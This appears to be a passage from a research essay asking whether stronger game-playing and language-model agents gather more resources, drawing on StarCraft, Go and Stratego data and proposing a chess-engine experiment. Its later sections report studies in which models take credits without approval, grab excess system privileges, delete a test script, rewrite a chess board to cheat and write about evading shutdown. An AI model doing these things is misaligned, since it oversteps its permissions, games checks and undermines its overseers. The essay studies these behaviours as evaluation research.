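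A few training mazes with spare keys may not be enough to teach an agent to handle them. Suppose the best possible score in every maze is 1, and an agent scores 1 in ordinary mazes but 0 in those with spare keys. If 2% of mazes have spare keys, its average is 0.98. Training that stops within 0.02 of the best possible average can therefore produce an agent that fails whenever there are spare keys.

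Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried to fix this by choosing training mazes according to regret, the gap between the agent's score and the best possible score in that maze. An agent that wastes time on spare keys has high regret in mazes that contain them, so the method selects those mazes more often. The most advanced version, which calculated the best possible score exactly, prevented the problem even when mazes with spare keys were extremely rare.

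Designers usually can't calculate that score, so other versions used the best score the agent had achieved in the maze. In the key game, one of these did worse than standard training. When chests are rare, an agent that chases keys may never get a good score, so its current score looks acceptable compared with its best. The method then fails to identify the mazes the agent most needs to practice.

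Designers can also create the problem by learning an agent's reward from human choices. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) warns that common methods don't separate what people want for its own sake from what they want as a means. If someone buys vegetables only to stay healthy, the learned reward may treat vegetables as the goal. In a simple example constructed in the paper, this mistake leads to very bad outcomes. Like KataGo, an agent with such a reward would collect a surplus because it is rewarded for doing so, but its designers wouldn't have intended this.

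In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), language models also picked up a key with no function in 17% of runs, perhaps because keys usually help players progress in games.

### Telling these agents apart

AlphaGo, KataGo and the key collector can all finish with more than they need, but for different reasons. AlphaGo may have a surplus because it has no reason to avoid one. KataGo is rewarded for a surplus, and the key collector learned to pursue one even though it wasn't rewarded for it.

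The invented coin game suggests how to distinguish them. Suppose an agent can pay its 200 coins now and win for certain, or first collect another 100 coins. If collecting has no downside, the choice tells us little, because even an agent indifferent to coins may collect them. If collecting adds a 1% risk of losing, an agent like AlphaGo should pay at once. An agent like KataGo should collect if 100 coins are worth more than that risk under its goal, which its designers can calculate from the formula. If an agent takes that risk even though its reward gives coins no value, it has either misjudged the risk or learned to pursue coins for their own sake.

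The remedies also differ. KataGo's designers can set the weight on score to zero, but the key collector's reward was already correct, so its designers have to change the training instead.

Greater skill would probably affect each agent differently. A stronger version of AlphaGo can recognize a won game earlier, so it can stop gathering points earlier. A stronger KataGo should win by more because it is better at getting the points its goal rewards. A key collector that navigates mazes faster could pick up more useless keys in the same time, unless the extra training also taught it when to stop. Neither study of the key game compared how many useless keys stronger and weaker agents collected.

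## Income, spending and losses in strategy games

StarCraft II players, unlike chess players, gain resources throughout the game. Each player starts with a base and a few workers, which gather minerals and gas. The player spends the minerals and gas on more workers, buildings and an army, and wins by destroying all the opponent's buildings. As in the invented coin game, a player who buys a worker has fewer minerals now but a higher income later. Both players' economies can grow at the same time.

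### Workers built in each league

StarCraft II's online ranking system, the ladder, has seven leagues, from Bronze up to Grandmaster, and pairs players of similar strength. In 2011 a player known as whatthefat copied figures by hand from the score screens of 2,084 ladder games and published the results in *Do you macro like a pro*, a post on the fan site Team Liquid. "Macro" is the players' word for running an economy.

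Over the first 28 minutes of a game, Grandmasters built an average of 3.7 workers a minute, or about 104 in total, while Bronze players built 1.5 a minute, or about 42. Grandmasters were 19 workers ahead of even the players in Master, the next league down. Since ladder opponents are about equally strong, both players in a typical Grandmaster game build at the faster rate. We would expect this if stronger players gather more, and chess games could not have shown it.

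However, whatthefat counted the workers that players built, not the ones still alive, so the totals include replacements for workers that the opponent killed. They also include workers that players of the Zerg, one of the game's three races, use up to make buildings. Some strategies stop building workers early in order to attack sooner, so part of the gap may come from the choice of strategy. The number also doesn't rise at every step of the ladder. It was about the same in Silver as in Gold, and about the same in Diamond as in Master.

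Even the best players eventually stop adding workers. The curves whatthefat fitted to Grandmaster games level off at about 81 workers for Protoss, 90 for Terran and 132 for Zerg.

### The spending quotient

Workers are useful only if the player spends what they bring in. Among Grandmasters, whatthefat found that unspent money roughly doubled with every extra 500 of income per minute. To explain this, suppose M is the money in a player's bank, I is income, and S(M) is how fast the player spends with that much in the bank. The bank then changes at the rate

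dM/dt = I − S(M)

and settles at the level where spending equals income. If spending rises with the logarithm of the bank, so that S(M) = k ln(M/A) for some constants k and A, that level is

M = A × exp(I/k)

Players spend faster as their unspent money grows, but each doubling of that money raises their spending rate by only the same fixed amount. A player whose income keeps growing therefore falls further behind in spending it. whatthefat wasn't sure why players spend this way, but suggested that it is physically hard to keep up with a large income, especially once the player's army has reached the game's size limit.

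The pattern was similar in every league, except that weaker players had more money unspent at any given income. whatthefat turned this difference into a score, the spending quotient or SQ:

SQ = 35 × (0.00137 × I − ln U) + 240

Here I is average income per minute, U is average unspent resources, and ln is the natural logarithm. The numbers 35 and 240 only stretch and shift the scale so that most scores fall between 0 and 100.

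*Spending quotient*, an article in the online competitive gaming encyclopedia Liquipedia, gives examples of players' scores. Dendroaspis, then one of the top 30 Grandmasters, earned 1,969 resources a minute, left 649 unspent on average and had a spending quotient of 108. A player called hard earned almost as much, 1,839 a minute, but left 8,913 unspent and had a spending quotient of 10.

whatthefat's follow-up, *SQ leaderboard by region*, compared groups near the top of the American ladder. The last column below, calculated from the formula, shows how much a player with the group's average score would leave unspent at an income of 1,000 a minute.

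| Group | Average SQ | Unspent at an income of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Master league | 72 | 478 |
| Grandmaster, top 100 | 82 | 359 |
| Grandmaster, top 10 | 88 | 303 |

Lower down, Silver to Diamond are close together, and the weakest Bronze players score far below Silver.

whatthefat had wondered whether the score would still work among the very best, whose opponents are also better at raiding their workers and disrupting their spending. It did. The gap between the top 10 and the top 100 rests on 300 games for each group and is very unlikely to be due to chance.

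### Do stronger players have less money in the bank?

Stronger players leave fewer resources unspent than weaker players with the same income, but a stronger player with a higher income may leave more. A player who earns 2,000 a minute and leaves 1,000 unspent gets a spending score of 94, while a player who earns 1,000 a minute and leaves 303 unspent gets 88. The first player scores higher despite having more than three times as much unspent.

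The top 100 score 10 points more than Master players, which means they have about 25% less unspent money at equal income. By the formula, an extra income of about 209 a minute would cancel that difference. If a worker brings in 40 a minute, that is the output of about five workers, and Grandmasters build 19 more workers than Master players over a long game. So the strongest players could well have as much unspent money as somewhat weaker ones, or more, while wasting a smaller share of what they earn.

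A study that recorded only each player's unspent money could therefore find almost any relation between it and strength, depending on how long the games lasted. *Improving StarCraft II Player League Prediction with Macro-Level Features*, by Chen, Aitchison and Sweetser, provides a partial check. They trained a program to predict a player's league from 11 features of a recorded game, including income, unspent money, number of workers and SQ. It predicted the correct league 61.7% of the time and was within one league 94.5% of the time.

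The most useful feature was actions per minute, the number of commands a player gives each minute. SQ came second, ahead of income, unspent money and workers. Unspent money relative to income thus seems to be a better guide to skill than either figure alone. But SQ is calculated from income and unspent money, and when features overlap like this, a prediction program may rely on one and make little use of the others. The low rank of the worker count doesn't mean that workers hardly matter. Chen and colleagues also had too few Bronze and Silver players to include, so their result covers only the upper five leagues.

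The importance of actions per minute makes it harder to apply these findings to programs. Grandmasters give about 300 commands a minute and Bronze players about 60. Spending money takes commands, so weaker players may let it pile up because they can't move their hands or attention fast enough, even if they know what to buy. A program that can give commands without effort might leave little money unspent whether it is weak or strong.

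Good spending is also only one part of good play. At a 2011 tournament in Orlando, the winner, HuK, had the lowest SQ of the top eight players. *SQ leaderboard by region* cites his skill at controlling units in battle as an explanation.

Unspent money sometimes has a purpose, unlike the extra 100 coins in the invented game. A player whose army has reached the size limit can't buy more units until some die, so a large bank late in the game may be meant to replace losses. Liquipedia warns that SQ may unfairly penalize players who save for this reason. It also notes that Protoss players save up between rounds of production because they make many units at once, and that this lowers their SQ even if they soon spend everything.

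For human players, we have measurements of two of the four meanings of accumulation. Stronger players build more of what produces income, and at a given income they leave fewer resources unspent. The figures don't show whether they also destroy more of the opponent's economy. Chen and colleagues included the number of enemy workers killed among their features, but they don't report how it changes from league to league.

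### AlphaStar's extra workers

DeepMind's AlphaStar was the first program to beat a top StarCraft II professional. In December 2018 it beat two professionals, TLO and MaNa, by five games to none each, but it lost an exhibition game to MaNa the next month. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes a later version that reached Grandmaster level with all three races and ranked above 99.8% of human players.

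AlphaStar learned first by imitating human games and then by playing against a large league of other versions of itself. It received +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and nothing for minerals or workers. That makes it a better subject for this question than a program whose designers assign a value to resources. But the later version's training also included bonuses for following build orders from human games and a penalty for straying too far from human-like play, so if AlphaStar builds workers as professionals do, it may be copying people.

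AlphaStar built more workers than professionals do. A base has a limited supply of minerals within reach, so beyond a certain number each new worker adds less income. Irpan (2019) observed that human players often stop adding workers before the base reaches its full mining capacity. AlphaStar kept adding them, even when this delayed its second base.

Opinions differed on whether AlphaStar's excess workers were good play. Team Liquid's report on the matches, *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration*, listed them among decisions that professionals would find questionable. Oriol Vinyals, one of the project's leaders, suggested in GamesBeat's *DeepMind’s AlphaStar AI sweeps StarCraft II pros in head-to-head match* that they might challenge what top players believe. MaNa also built extra workers in the exhibition game and won, but said afterward that it was too early to tell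 whether doing so was right.

Irpan thought the strategy was reasonable because spare workers protect a player's income against raids. Suppose a base has work for 16 workers, and extra workers add no income. If a raid kills 6 workers, a player who started with 16 has 10 left and loses 37.5% of their income, while a player who started with 20 has 14 left and loses only 12.5%.

AlphaGo's spare points in Go came when the win was already safe. AlphaStar builds its extra workers early, while the game is still open and the money could go toward a second base or an army, so indifference is a less likely explanation for them. Either the workers help AlphaStar win, or it overvalues them and wins anyway because of its other strengths.

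The second possibility is hard to dismiss, because AlphaStar controlled its units extremely well. It relied heavily on Stalkers, units that can jump short distances, attacking with them from several sides and then pulling back. It averaged about 280 actions a minute, fewer than the professionals, but Irpan reports that viewers saw bursts of 900 or even 1,500 in battle. A player who can win fights with such control can still win the game despite some mistakes in running an economy.

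### More workers and sacrificed Oracles

DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) describes how strategies changed over the 14 days of league training. Early agents favored risky quick attacks. Later agents abandoned these for other strategies, such as building extra workers at a base to strengthen their economy, or sacrificing two Oracles, a kind of flying unit, to disrupt the opponent's workers.

The first example fits the view that stronger agents gather more resources, and the second fits the view that they give them up more readily. Both changes appeared as the agents improved, and they don't conflict. Extra workers raise or protect the player's own income, while the player sacrifices Oracles to reduce the opponent's. The investor in the invented coin game made the same kind of trade by spending 50 coins on a raid.

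DeepMind offers these as examples and gives no counts, so we don't know how common either strategy became. The later paper charts the types of unit the Protoss agents built over 44 days of training, but Vinyals and colleagues left out workers to make the chart easier to read. They also scaled the numbers to the most common unit, so the chart shows how the mix of units changed but not the total built.

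The evidence on losses also consists of remarks. In DeepMind's second *AlphaStar* post (October 2019), TLO praised the later version for knowing exactly when to fight and when to withdraw. Such an agent probably loses fewer units needlessly, but it may also accept heavier losses when a fight is worth it, so the remark doesn't show whether it loses more or fewer units overall.

AlphaStar's recorded games may provide better evidence. DeepMind tested the later version against people at three stages of training and released recordings of the games. AlphaStar played 30 to 60 games per race at each stage. After training only to imitate human players, its average rating on the game's own scale was 3,699, above 84% of human players. By the end of training, its rating was 6,275 with the Protoss, 6,048 with the Terrans and 5,835 with the Zerg.

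Anyone could therefore compare the workers, income, unspent money and losses of the same program at very different strengths. The stages share one design and one limit on the speed of commands, which would remove much of the problem of differences in human hand speed. But the stronger versions faced stronger opponents on the ladder, so the comparison, like whatthefat's, would show how evenly matched games change as both sides improve, rather than what a better player does against the same opponent.

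### Games that reward winning and games that reward gold

*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes an agent for Generals.io, an online strategy game in which players conquer territory that produces troops and try to capture the enemy general. The agent learned by playing itself, so unlike AlphaStar it did not depend on human games. Its reward depended only on whether it won or lost. It finished first in all ten weekly standings of a two-month run on the public ladder, and beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

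The agent gets no reward for holding troops or land, so any tendency to gather them would have to come from their usefulness in winning. The match scores measure the agent's strength, but not whether its holdings grew as it learned. Straka and colleagues also released a simulator that runs more than 40 million frames a second on a single graphics processor, so counting troops and territory for earlier and later versions of the agent should take little computing time. As in the coin game, researchers would need to count at several points in each game, because conquering land uses up troops before it produces any.

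Dota 2 illustrates why the reward matters. Two teams of five heroes fight to destroy the main building in each other's base. Heroes earn gold, which buys equipment, and experience, which makes them stronger. OpenAI Five, the subject of OpenAI's *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), defeated a professional team and 99.4% of its online opponents, according to Vinyals and colleagues, who contrast its handcrafted rewards with AlphaStar's training. OpenAI directly rewarded its agents for earning gold, so if they earned more as they improved, they may only have been getting better at what they were rewarded for. Like KataGo with its extra points, an agent with such a reward may also accept a lower chance of winning to get more gold.

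How such a reward is calculated can also determine whether an agent earns gold or hoards it. An agent rewarded once for each piece of gold it earns, with no penalty for spending it, has a reason to raise its income but not to save. An agent rewarded at every moment for the gold it holds has a reason to delay buying equipment.

A reward for gold would be less of a problem for evidence that stronger agents sacrifice more. If an agent gave up more gold as it improved, despite being rewarded for gold, it would have to be getting something it valued more. Researchers would still need to check that the agent wasn't also rewarded for whatever it got in exchange. If it received a bonus for destroying buildings, for example, it might give up gold to destroy one because the bonus was larger than the reward for the gold, rather than because doing so helped it win.

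### Pieces and secrets in Stratego

Stratego players have no income, but they have a resource that chess players lack, which is the secrecy of their pieces' ranks. Each player has 40 pieces and can see the ranks of only their own. When one piece attacks another, both players learn the two ranks, and the weaker piece leaves the board. The aim is to capture the opponent's flag, so a player with fewer pieces can still have an advantage if the opponent doesn't know which of them are strong.

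A simplified example shows what a secret can be worth. A player has five unidentified pieces, one of them strong and the other four worth 2 points each. The opponent has an attacker worth 8 points that beats any of the four but loses to the strong one. If the opponent attacks one of the five at random, it gains 2 points with a probability of 4/5 and loses 8 with a probability of 1/5:

4/5 × 2 − 1/5 × 8 = 0

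The attack isn't worth making while the opponent doesn't know which of the five pieces is the strong one. If the player uses the strong piece to capture something worth 1 point, the capture reveals its rank. The opponent can then avoid it and safely attack the other four, gaining 2 points each time. A good player would therefore decline the capture, but a researcher who counts only captured pieces would see no reason for that choice.

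DeepNash, introduced in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), reached the level of human experts at Stratego. It learned to set up and move its pieces by playing against itself, without searching ahead. Ataraxos, introduced in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025), adds a search during play. It beat the most decorated human player in the game's history by a large margin, and used far less computing power and data than earlier projects.

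DeepNash's training aims at a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only their own. An equilibrium strategy has to limit what its moves reveal. If a player advanced boldly only with strong pieces, an opponent could learn their ranks without attacking them. The player must therefore sometimes advance weak pieces boldly too, and accept that some of these bluffs will fail and lose a piece.

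There is good reason to expect strong Stratego players to give up some pieces to keep the identities of others hidden, but we can't tell from the programs' match results whether they do this more as they improve. Researchers could find out by counting, after every move, how many pieces each side has left and how many of those the opponent has not yet identified. If stronger versions had fewer pieces than weaker ones at the same point in the game, but more unidentified pieces, that would suggest they sacrifice more material to hide information.

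## What this means for tests of power-seeking

Researchers also test language models for power-seeking, usually by giving them a task in which they could take money, computing power or access that they shouldn't. We can't infer from games how these models will behave. As Thorstad points out, arguments about power-seeking may depend on technical assumptions about a system's architecture, and a chess engine has little in common with a language model. But researchers who count a model's permissions can make the same mistakes as those who count chess pieces.

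### Four checks

Researchers should measure the resource separately from the score. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player climbs a ladder on the way to a key. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* describes an agent that climbed to the top rung and stayed there indefinitely. Its reward function, which was learned from data, gave reward for positions close to success. An observer might think the agent valued the top rung as a means to the key, when it was actually rewarded for standing there.

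Test designers should also know how much the agent needs. Observers couldn't agree on whether AlphaStar's extra workers were wasteful because nobody knew how many it needed, whereas the designers of the key-and-chest mazes knew exactly which keys were useless. *Human Values Matter* (2026), a study of simulated communities of language-model agents, counts an attack on another agent as power-seeking if the attacker already has enough resources, but as self-preservation if the attacker needs them to survive.

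Tests of power-seeking should compare agents that differ in strength but have the same goal. The Go program SAI won by far more points when it played for a higher score, so a researcher who compared two programs with different goals could mistake the effect of the goal for an effect of strength.

Finally, researchers should choose the measure before they see the data. In Pohl's 2024 list of chess engines, strength is only weakly linked to the share of wins that include a sacrifice, but very strongly linked to the number of such wins per 100 games. A researcher who chose between these measures after seeing the data could report either result.

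### Points and power in text games

MACHIAVELLI, an early test that Pan and colleagues published in 2023, consists of 134 text-based games. The player reads a scene, picks an action from a list and earns points for reaching the story's goals. Labels on the scenes record harmful acts and gains in power, which can come from physical energy, money, social influence or effects on other people's well-being. According to the survey *AI Deception* (2023), Pan and colleagues found that agents trained only for reward were the best at reaching goals and behaved unethically most often.

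*Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar comparison on ten of the games. The table gives points as a percentage of those available, and power relative to an agent that picks actions at random.

| Agent | Points | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 12.0 | 100 |
| Language model (LLaMA 2 7B) | 12.8 | 101 |
| Trained on points | 29.7 | 164 |
| Trained on points, with a penalty for harm and power | 27.7 | 106 |

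The agent trained to maximize points earned two and a half times as many as the random agent and gained 64% more power, as we would expect if stronger agents gather more. But it didn't need most of that power, since the penalized agent kept 89% of the improvement in points with only 10% of the increase in power. The easiest way to score seems to have involved gaining power, although another way was almost as good.

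The power measure adds up gains over every scene, so an agent whose story lasts longer has more chances to gain power. The trained agent also trespassed 97% more and deceived people 42% more than the random agent, so it may partly have done more of everything. This is probably not the whole explanation, since the penalized agent scored nearly as well and presumably got about as far in the stories.

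The comparison has two other problems. If a story gives points for becoming rich or influential, power is part of the score. The comparison also lacks agents of intermediate skill, because the language model scored barely better than random play. Measuring the agent's power at several points during its 50,000 training steps would show whether power keeps rising as the agent improves.

### Written answers about shutdown and self-copying

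*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) examines whether reinforcement learning makes language models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Its test, InstrumentalEval, gives a model 76 scenarios in six categories, including evading shutdown, running copies of itself and deceiving people. Another model judges whether each response shows the behavior.

Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, gave this test to one open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, at 16 stages of its training. The judge flagged 25.0% of responses at the first stage, 38.2% after training on preferences between answers, and 46.1% after 200 steps of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The figure then fell to 11.8% by the last stage. Whether training appears to increase or reduce the behavior therefore depends on which later stage a researcher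 compares with the first.

The final drop is fairly convincing, because 13 scenarios changed from flagged to unflagged and only 3 changed the other way. The height of the peak is less certain, because a second judge agreed with the first on only 55% of the responses at step 200, compared with 88% at the end. Alparslan and colleagues capped responses at 1,024 tokens (word fragments). If the model learned to reason at greater length, more of its later responses may have hit the cap before they reached anything a judge could flag.

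Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, used the same scenarios to compare a small and a large version of the model Qwen3, with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters. Each prompt ended with a short text that either encouraged the model to protect its ability to act or told it to accept human control. These are the shares of flagged responses:

| Version | Encouraging text | Restraining text |
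|---|---|---|
| Instruct, 4 billion | 71.8% | 4.2% |
| Instruct, 30 billion | 81.7% | 2.8% |
| Thinking, 4 billion | 81.7% | 9.9% |
| Thinking, 30 billion | 73.2% | 4.2% |

The larger Instruct model had the higher rate with one added text and the lower rate with the other, perhaps because it follows instructions better. The larger Thinking model had the lower rate with both. Hoscilowicz warns against drawing strong conclusions from differences of a few percentage points, but the effect of the added text is far too large to be noise. A comparison of stronger and weaker models can therefore be misleading if their instructions differ even slightly.

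InstrumentalEval also has no resource to count, because a model that describes how it would copy itself hasn't acquired anything. The scenarios also don't specify how many resources a task requires. The test can show whether stronger models write about gaining control more often, but not whether they acquire more resources.

### Shortcuts at work

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tests models on practical tasks in a simulated computer system. In one, a team is running out of cloud credits. The model can reduce the team's usage and request an extension, or take credits from another team without the required approval. A program inspects the system afterward and records separately whether the model completed the task and whether it took the shortcut.

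Ten models each attempted seven tasks, each in eight versions, with three runs per version. They took the shortcut in 86 of the 1,680 runs (5.1%). Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 57 of the 86, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never took it.

Comparing the different versions gives good evidence that the shortcut's usefulness affects whether models take it. In the standard version, they took it in 4 of 210 runs. When the approved method could not work, the number rose to 37. When the rules allowed the shortcut, models took it in 17 runs if it helped with the task but in only 1 if it didn't. Telling the models that success was critical had no effect.

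But an agent can break a rule without gathering a surplus. In one run where the approved method could not work, GLM-5.1 was 500 credits short and broke the rule by taking exactly 500 from the other team. GPT-5.5 faced the same shortfall, reported it and left the task unfinished.

The study gives no sign that stronger models take more shortcuts, but its design makes such an effect hard to detect. The models completed 98.9% of tasks when the approved method was available, so completion rates don't show which are stronger. Models from different companies also differ in many ways besides strength. Within the Gemini family, the more capable Pro model took 28 shortcuts and Flash took 29.

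The measure was mostly fixed, since the same program scored every run. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues added two cases by hand and later found three doubtful ones, which they reported but left in the count.

### Taking more access than a task needs

Other tests from 2026 look for surplus directly. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) had seven models do routine jobs as administrators of a Linux computer. One job is to create a user who can only read log files. A model that also gives itself full control of the machine has taken more than it needs. A judge model flagged 51 of 2,800 tasks, and human reviewers agreed with 40 of those flags.

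Azarm and colleagues give completion rates for five of the models, which vary with the wording of the prompt:

| Model | Tasks completed | Tasks with power-seeking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75–81% | 1.03% |
| GPT-5.2 | 57–75% | 1.54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42–44% | 0.78% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 31–43% | 0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 20–38% | 0.28% |

The two models that completed the most tasks also sought power most often. But the power-seeking rates come from only about 4, 6, 3, 0 and 1 cases, out of 400 tasks per model. Completion is also a flawed measure of strength here, because some models cheated. GPT-5.2, for example, deleted a test script after failing to set up a server. Grok 4 Fast gave up on hard tasks after four or five attempts, which left it fewer opportunities to misbehave.

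Gemini 2.5 Pro, which isn't in the table, had the highest rate, 5.56%. It often finished one job and started the next on its list without waiting for instructions. Azarm and colleagues attribute much of this to hallucination rather than strategy. They also rewrote the judge's instructions after noticing that it flagged too many harmless actions, so they had seen some of its verdicts before they finalized the measure.

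*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) defines in advance what access each task requires, which avoids arguments about it. Each of its 544 cases offers three tools with narrow access and three with broad access, and any of the six can do the job. The narrow tools sometimes fail temporarily, for example from a connection error. A model counts as taking too much access if it uses a broad tool before it has tried all the narrow ones.

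In this test, the weaker models generally took more access. Qwen3-8B took more than it needed in 64.9% of cases and LLaMA-3.1-8B in 55.9%, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. GPT-5.2 started with a broad tool in only 5 cases, but switched to a broad tool in 13 cases after trying one narrow tool and in 35 after trying two. Much of its surplus access therefore looks like a precaution against further failures.

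*FORTIS* by Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a similar design, with less consistent results. Models chose among 20 "skills", which are sets of instructions for a type of task, and the researchers knew the least powerful skill that was sufficient for each request. The ten models failed on 35.5% to 52.7% of 600 requests, mostly by choosing a skill that was too powerful. Claude Opus 4.7 failed less often than the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 (35.5% against 40.3%), but GPT-5.5 failed more often than the smaller GPT-5.4-mini (51.2% against 45.5%).

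Li and colleagues didn't tell the models to prefer narrow access, and they made the broader skills more convenient to use. So a model may have chosen a broad skill because it was easier, or because it had no reason to avoid the extra access, much as AlphaGo had no reason to keep extra points. Neither study of access isolates the effect of strength, since large and small models usually differ in their training too.

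### The comparison with talking apes

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on scheming by AI systems, including power-seeking, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The chimpanzee Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan, which became a famous piece of evidence in that research. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded all of another chimpanzee's interactions with its trainers and found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting its signs. After he published these results, funders withdrew from the field.

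Summerfield and colleagues see similar problems in AI research. They argue that researchers rely too much on anecdotes, often omit control conditions, don't clearly define what they are testing, and describe models as if they had human intentions. In one of their examples, researchers reported that language models often cheat when they play chess against Stockfish. The claim seems justified for OpenAI's o3, which tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games, but the researchers also counted unexpected moves as cheating, and those might just be bad moves.

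They also suggest a control. Suppose a model is told to finish a set of problems and also to let itself be shut down, and it sometimes keeps working. It may be resisting shutdown, or it may be handling contradictory instructions inconsistently. To tell which, researchers could give it a harmless task with equally contradictory instructions, such as recommending one dessert after learning that another is better.

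A researcher who worked on four of the criticized papers agreed that controls are essential for measuring how often a model misbehaves. But one clear violation is enough to disprove a claim that a model always follows its rules. The researcher also defended describing models in terms of beliefs and desires, arguing that a model can play a character and we can describe what that character wants.

Summerfield and colleagues anticipated the defense of single examples. They compare relying on one example to judging a tennis player by one wrong line call, which could be cheating or a mistake. A single example can show that a model is able to take resources it shouldn't have, but the critics are right that it can't show whether stronger models do so more often.

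Some newer tests include the kind of controls they asked for. The paired versions in *Instrumental Choices* separate the effect of permission from that of usefulness. As a check, Azarm and colleagues told a model outright to gain extra privileges, and their judge flagged all 40 runs. This shows that the judge detects obvious power-seeking, though it may miss subtler cases.

### A chess test that could be run now

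A test with chess engines can satisfy all four checks at once, because researchers can replace an engine's goal and change its search depth independently. The test proposed here gives engines random goals, as Beal and Smith did, but keeps each goal fixed throughout the game, as in Greer's experiment with the king-advancing Stockfish.

To create a goal, researchers assign a random number between 0 and 1 to each of the 64 squares, and a random number to each result (win, loss or draw). After each of its moves, up to move 60, the engine scores the number on its king's square. If the game ends before move 60, the engine scores the number for that result on every remaining move.

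The score doesn't include material, because neither player can capture a king. It also gives no special value to checkmate, so winning isn't a hidden objective. The engine earns points on every move, so it has no incentive to put off reaching a good square, as Greer's engine may have done.

Researchers would draw 200 of these goals and give the engine four search budgets for each, from 100 to 100,000 positions per move. At each budget, it would play 100 games against the same ordinary chess engines, from the same openings and with each color equally often. That makes 80,000 games, fewer than in Pohl's 2024 tournament. If the engine doesn't earn more points on average with larger budgets, the extra search hasn't made it stronger, and researchers can't use the results to answer the question.

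At moves 10, 20 and 30, a program would play out any captures under way, then count both sides' material and legal moves. If a game ended before one of these moves, the program would use the final position. The main measure, announced in advance, would be how much the engine's own material at move 30 changes between the smallest and largest budgets.

The test's precision depends more on the number of goals than on the number of games, because the claim is about goals. If the change in material varies across goals with a standard deviation of 3 points, the standard error of the average over 200 goals is 3/√200, or about 0.21. The test would then probably detect an average change of 0.6 points, which is less than a pawn.

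Four additions would make the results easier to interpret:

- In some games, the engine starts without a knight. The drop in its score shows what the knight is worth to it at each budget, without dividing by the value of a pawn.
- In another set of games, the opponents' search budgets rise along with the engine's, so that it can't gain material merely because its opponents blunder more than it does.
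- The engine normally assumes that its opponent wants to lower its score. In some games it instead expects ordinary chess moves, which shows how much of its behavior depends on that assumption of rivalry.
- A second set of goals assigns the numbers to the squares of the opponent's king, in case the results depend on how researchers draw the goals.

Testing for surplus requires positions simple enough for a computer to work out every line. For example, the engine's king might stand on its best square, worth 0.95, where nothing can disturb it before move 60 and another piece can make the waiting moves. An enemy pawn stands next to it on a square worth 0.40, and only the king can take it. If the pawn poses no threat, capturing it and stepping back loses 0.55 points and gains nothing. An engine that does this is either miscalculating or collecting material it doesn't need.

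The three views make different predictions:

| View | Expected result as search increases | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger agents gather more | The engine has more material at move 30 for most goals | Its material stays level or falls, although it earns more points |
| Stronger agents give up resources more readily | The engine has less material relative to its opponent, and a missing knight costs it fewer points | Its relative material rises, and a missing knight costs it more points |
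| Games cannot settle the matter | The direction of the change depends on the set of goals or the assumed opponent | The direction is the same in every version and again with newly drawn goals |

If strength had no effect, material would rise for about 100 of the 200 goals, and rarely for more than 114 or fewer than 86.

Counting the opponent's material as well separates sacrifices from even trades. Legal moves need a prediction of their own, to avoid the circularity problem.

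A consistent result would still leave skeptics the objection that a chess engine can act only on the board.

Two of the views could also both be partly right. With more search, the engine might have more material at move 30 and still sacrifice pieces more often. To tell sacrifices from blunders, researchers should save the engine's predicted line of play each time it loses material.
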